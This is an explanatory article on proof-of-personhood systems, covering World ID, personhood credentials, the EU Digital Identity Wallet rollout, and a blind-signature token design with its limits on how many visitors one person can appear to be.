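A World ID proof shows that someone has access to the key, but it is weak evidence that the enrolled person is present at the time. Adding a selfie gives some evidence of presence, with all the weaknesses of selfie checks, and even an honest user may have left the task to software. World is building tools that let AI agents act for a verified person, so some of its customers want the proof to work when that person is absent.

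Zoom wants to use World ID to defend video calls against deepfakes. These calls depend on the right person being present, so proof that a caller is a unique human isn't enough. A World ID doesn't include a name. Unless the company has already linked its real finance chief to a particular World ID, an impostor can enrol at an Orb as himself, join the meeting with the finance chief's face and truthfully prove that he is a unique human.

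## Government identity wallets as anonymous proof of personhood

World had to build its register of people from nothing by scanning their irises. Governments already keep registers of their residents, so a state could vouch that a website's visitor is a real and unique person without a scan. To keep her anonymous, the state would have to do this without telling the website who she is or learning which websites she visits.

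### At most one credential from each issuer

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. First, an issuer gives each person at most one, and requires holders to renew it or verify their identity again from time to time, so that a stolen or sold credential loses its value. Second, the holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. A forum could then permanently ban a user without learning her name.

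The limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone who enrols with five issuers can hold five credentials. The paper argues for this over a single worldwide credential, because a sole issuer would have too much power over who takes part online. A spammer with five accounts is still much less of a problem than one with 5,000.

According to the paper, the scheme relies on AI being unable to pass as a human offline or break modern cryptography. The first limitation helps only if the holder had to appear in person at some stage.

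Two of the paper's three corresponding authors were affiliated with OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded the company behind World ID. The paper states that it endorses no particular system.

### Risks and objections

The paper lists four areas of risk: unequal access, free expression, concentrated power, and attacks or errors. About 850 million people have no official identification, so credentials based on state documents would exclude them at first. Readers might dismiss anything written by people without a credential, and a hostile government could silence critics by denying them one. Services could enforce unfair rules with their new power to exclude people. An issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own use, and a dishonest website could trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending their credential needed renewing.

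In MIT's *3 Questions*, the co-author Tobin South adds that enrolling in person could be dangerous in some countries, and proposes having a variety of issuers. But an issuer that lets people enrol from home loses some of the protection that comes from AI's inability to appear in person.

Critics replied within days on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. One of them, van Deventer (2024), predicted farms of people who would authenticate all day on behalf of AI systems. He asked whether a cap, such as two uses an hour and ten a day, would help, and how anyone could enforce it. A cap that low would also block many honest people, who may visit more than ten websites in a morning.

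In the same exchange, Daniel Hardman raised the more basic objection that the credential depends on identity as well as humanity, because an issuer has to recognise people it has seen before to give each person only one. He also objected to institutions certifying who is a person, since a trafficked child without papers is still a person. In a later message that Herman (2025) quotes, Hardman called it "naive and terrifying" to confuse personhood with citizenship.

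Hardman proposes that people issue credentials to each other whenever they meet, so one phone might hold thousands. Manu Sporny, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered that credentials work only if people already trust the issuers. He agreed that governments should not be the only source of such proof, but expected them to be a primary one "for some time to come" (quoted in Hardman, 2025).

Hardman has a good point about the name, because a website shouldn't conclude that a visitor without a credential is a machine. But his alternative doesn't limit how many accounts one person can have. A group of friends could vouch for each other's second and third accounts as easily as for their first. Their vouching might be enough to show that a human is involved, but it would do little against a Sybil attack.

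### Whom people would trust to issue it

In the 2025 interviews by Ide and Sharma, participants preferred different credential issuers for different uses. *Verifying Humanness* (Sharma, 2025) reports that for government services they preferred a national or local authority because it was familiar and could act if something went wrong. For social media they preferred private companies under outside oversight, and one participant rejected a government credential as "another layer of surveillance just to log into Instagram". For health and financial claims, they favoured non-profit bodies supervised by the government, or companies in those industries.

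The participants also cared about what data they would have to hand over and whether they could enrol remotely. They thought proof of personhood could make gaming and survey platforms fairer, since people with several accounts can take advantage of everyone else. They often considered face recognition more resilient than fingerprints, although a forger can find most people's faces online. They suggested a visual, interactive check that a human is present to stop fraudsters from deceiving people during enrolment.

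### The wallet that EU states owe their residents

Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires each of the 27 member states to provide at least one European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that stores official credentials. It is free for individuals, and using it is voluntary. The deadline is 24 December 2026, two years after the first detailed rules came into force, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). Manaila and Tullis explain that a state can build its own wallet, have a private company provide one, or recognise a certified independent wallet.

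Most states will be late with their wallets. Only three had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In late October, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by a wallet vendor, listed three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. The tracker covers 37 European jurisdictions, some of them outside the EU.

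On 2 December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may be why he did not count wallets already in use. Latvia now expects to launch in the first half of 2027. Germany plans to launch in early 2027, according to the German government's *Frequently asked questions*, and so does Czechia, according to Biometric Update's *Czechia's EUDI Wallet to go live in early 2027*.

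### What the wallet can prove today

The wallet's main credential is its person identification data (PID), a state-signed set of details such as name and date of birth. EU rules require each person's set to be unique within the member state. An online service can ask for proof that a visitor holds a PID without asking for any of the details. The wallet then returns the signed credential, with the details hidden, and proof that the phone holds the matching key. According to a Commission discussion paper that Porcelli cites, this is sufficient evidence of a human user, provided a limit on use prevents people from reusing it.

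This proof hides the holder's name but is not anonymous. The signed credential looks the same each time, so two websites that compare records can tell they had the same visitor. If a website shares the credential with the authority that issued it, the authority can identify the holder. A wallet can carry a batch of copies and use each one once, but this protects the holder only from the websites, because the authority could still recognise every copy.

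A zero-knowledge proof would let the wallet prove that it holds a valid PID without revealing the credential. One such method takes less than a second on a phone, but its published version reveals at least one detail about the holder, and the EU's reference app does not enable it.

From 24 December, websites must also register before they can request anything from a wallet. Few small blogs are likely to register. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

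### How to sign something without seeing it

Clear Human Web, a design by the independent researcher Porcelli (last revised in October 2026), puts one registered organisation, the issuer, between the wallet and the websites. The issuer checks the PID and gives the user's browser a supply of anonymous tokens. The browser uses up one token at each website it visits.

The tokens are anonymous because the issuer signs them blind, a technique that the cryptographer David Chaum proposed for digital payments in the early 1980s. It works as if you wrote a random number on a slip of paper and sealed it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The issuer signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. Once you take the slip out, anyone can check the signature, but the issuer did not see the number when signing.

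Arithmetic can do the same job as the envelope. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power of 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power of 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which should give the original number.

1. The browser chooses the token 5 and a secret mask, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³, which gives 40, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7.
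2. The issuer signs the 7. The remainder of 7⁷ is 28, which it sends back.
3. The browser divides 28 by its mask and gets 14, the issuer's signature on the token 5.
4. A website checks the signature. The remainder of 14³ is 5, so the token is valid.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the website sees only 5 and 14. Other tokens with other masks would also have produced a 7, so the two parties can't match their records even if they cooperate. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the secret number impractical to work out.

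### From the wallet to the website

At the start of each period, which Porcelli calls an epoch, the browser asks the issuer for new tokens. The wallet shows its PID with the personal details hidden, along with a pseudonym it generated for this issuer. The issuer checks that the PID is genuine and that the state has not revoked it. It records the pseudonym and how many times it has supplied tokens, then blindly signs a fixed number, *k*, of new tokens.

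When the user visits a participating website, the site lists the issuers it accepts and the browser sends a token from one of them. The site checks the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that nobody has spent the token there before, and lets the visitor browse for a limited time. The site contacts neither the issuer nor the wallet, so Porcelli argues that it doesn't have to register. At the end of the period the issuer changes its key, and any unspent tokens expire.

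The EU is already promoting a similar arrangement for a single fact, the user's age. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make an age-checking app available by the end of the year, and websites that rely on it don't have to register. But the provider of the age proofs sees each proof before the user presents it, so it could help a website trace the user.

### How many visitors one person can be

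Since each visit costs a token, the supply of tokens limits how many different visitors one person can pretend to be. If a website accepts several issuers, the limit for one person on that site in one period is the sum of their quotas:

visitors ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ + …

Suppose a website accepts issuer A, which gives out 5 tokens per period, and issuer B, which gives out 10. One person can then appear as at most 15 visitors, provided both issuers are honest and each person has only one pseudonym with each issuer.

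| Situation | Tokens from A | Tokens from B | Most visitors one person can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| The person has three pseudonyms at each issuer | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Issuer B signs tokens without counting them | 5 | unlimited | unlimited |

Today's wallets don't enforce the second condition. Their specification requires wallets to let users hold several pseudonyms at the same organisation and delete them, so a user who has used up her tokens can create a new pseudonym and ask for more. A person may also have more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.

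The issuer could count requests by PID instead of by pseudonym, since it sees the same signed credential each time. But this would stop working if wallets improved privacy by using a fresh copy of the PID for every request. The EU's technical documents describe limiting the number of pseudonyms per person as necessary in the long run, but the current design does not support this. Until it does, the scheme can show that someone with a PID vouched for a visitor, but it can't reliably limit how many different visitors one person can appear to be.

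Even with better wallets, quotas of 5 and 10 would be too small. The same tokens must cover all the websites a person visits, so Porcelli expects issuers to set *k* well above what ordinary reading requires. Someone who visits 30 participating sites a day needs 210 tokens a week, and could use them all on one site to appear as 210 people. That limit might be acceptable for a newspaper trying to keep out mass scraping, but it would be useless for an online vote.

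Porcelli's long-term version avoids this. The phone would derive one pseudonym per website from the PID, much as World ID does with its nullifiers, so each person would count as one visitor on each site. This version needs zero-knowledge proofs with built-in pseudonyms, which the Commission's specifications don't yet cover.

### Where tokens fail

People can still sell access to their tokens, but the quota limits how much each person can supply. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that members of the Idena project sold access to their keys. The design also deliberately lets an AI agent spend its owner's tokens with her permission, and the website can't tell whether she or the agent is reading. Porcelli accepts this because the aim is to exclude programs that nobody vouches for.

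A dishonest issuer is more dangerous, since it can sign tokens for people who don't exist. Every website that accepts the issuer's tokens will admit these fake people until someone removes the issuer from the trusted list. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain that list and how quickly they should act.

Dishonest websites can also use their visitors' tokens to pose as visitors elsewhere, because a token spent on one site is still unspent at every other site that accepts the same issuer. Porcelli notes that this doesn't reveal who the visitor is. But a site that collects tokens from 100,000 visitors could pose as 100,000 people on a rival's site, which is a large-scale Sybil attack. The browser can prevent this by requesting a token that works on only one site, but it would have to contact the issuer during the visit.

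Contacting the issuer just before visiting a website weakens the user's anonymity. If only one person requested a token in the minute before a visit, the issuer and the website could work together to guess who the visitor was. The design therefore has browsers collect tokens in advance by default. It doesn't hide network addresses, which can link a person's visits unless she uses an anonymity network such as Tor. A token also names its issuer, so if each country has its own, the website learns which country the visitor's identity comes from.

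The anonymity also makes abuse harder to punish. A website can end a visitor's session but can't recognise her when she returns with another token, and the issuer never learns what she did. So the version Porcelli considers deployable can't offer the lasting ban that Adler and colleagues describe as a main benefit of personhood credentials.

The state can still exclude someone by revoking her PID. Her remaining tokens work until the end of the period, and then she can't get more. People without a PID can't take part, including most people outside the EU and residents without a suitable phone. A public service that admitted only token holders would need another way to admit people without a PID, and bots would probably try to use it too.

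### When a selfie opens the wallet

All of this assumes that the state gave the PID to the right person. Adler and colleagues accept a passport as evidence for remote enrolment, because its holder must have gone through the in-person steps to get it. But a passport shows only that somebody once appeared before an official. If the state uses a selfie to compare the applicant with the passport photo, the proof of personhood depends on the kind of face check that criminals have already beaten at banks. Adler and colleagues also urge standards bodies to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks without an additional safeguard.

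EU law grades electronic identities as low, substantial or high, and requires the wallet to reach the high level. People can enrol with an existing electronic identity at that level, or with one at the substantial level combined with extra remote checks that together meet the high standard. The Commission published detailed rules for this, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798, on 8 April 2026, according to Namirial's *9 months to the EUDI Wallet* (2026).

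States therefore start from different evidence of identity. Germany's design takes the identity from the chip in the national identity card, which the holder reads with a phone and unlocks with a PIN. France's existing identity app also reads the card's chip, and users who want a certified identity have to visit a town hall. Italy's first national wallet accepted SPID, a digital identity that many Italians had been able to get by video.

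When identification requires a card's chip and a PIN, even a perfect copy of the victim's face doesn't help a thief, who needs the card and the PIN. The cardholder can still lend both to someone else, but the quota limits this form of renting. The circular dependence is strongest where showing a face on a screen is enough to get the wallet or the earlier identity used to open it.

Suppose a state enrolled people with a photograph of their identity card and a liveness check as good as the one in the Brno experiment, which accepted 2.8% of attacks. A criminal with pictures of 10,000 stolen cards could expect to open about 280 wallets. With 15 tokens per wallet, the criminal could pose as 4,200 different visitors to a single website in each period. Blind signatures would prevent the state from linking those visits to the wallets, just as they do for legitimate users.

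A forged selfie does not add a new person to the state's register, so a criminal can open wallets only in the names of people already on it. The most useful victims would be residents who never install a wallet, because they have no account that could stop working and alert them. The state could send a letter to the registered address whenever someone opens a wallet, which would also reach people without a phone. It would have to send one too when someone enrols again after losing a phone.
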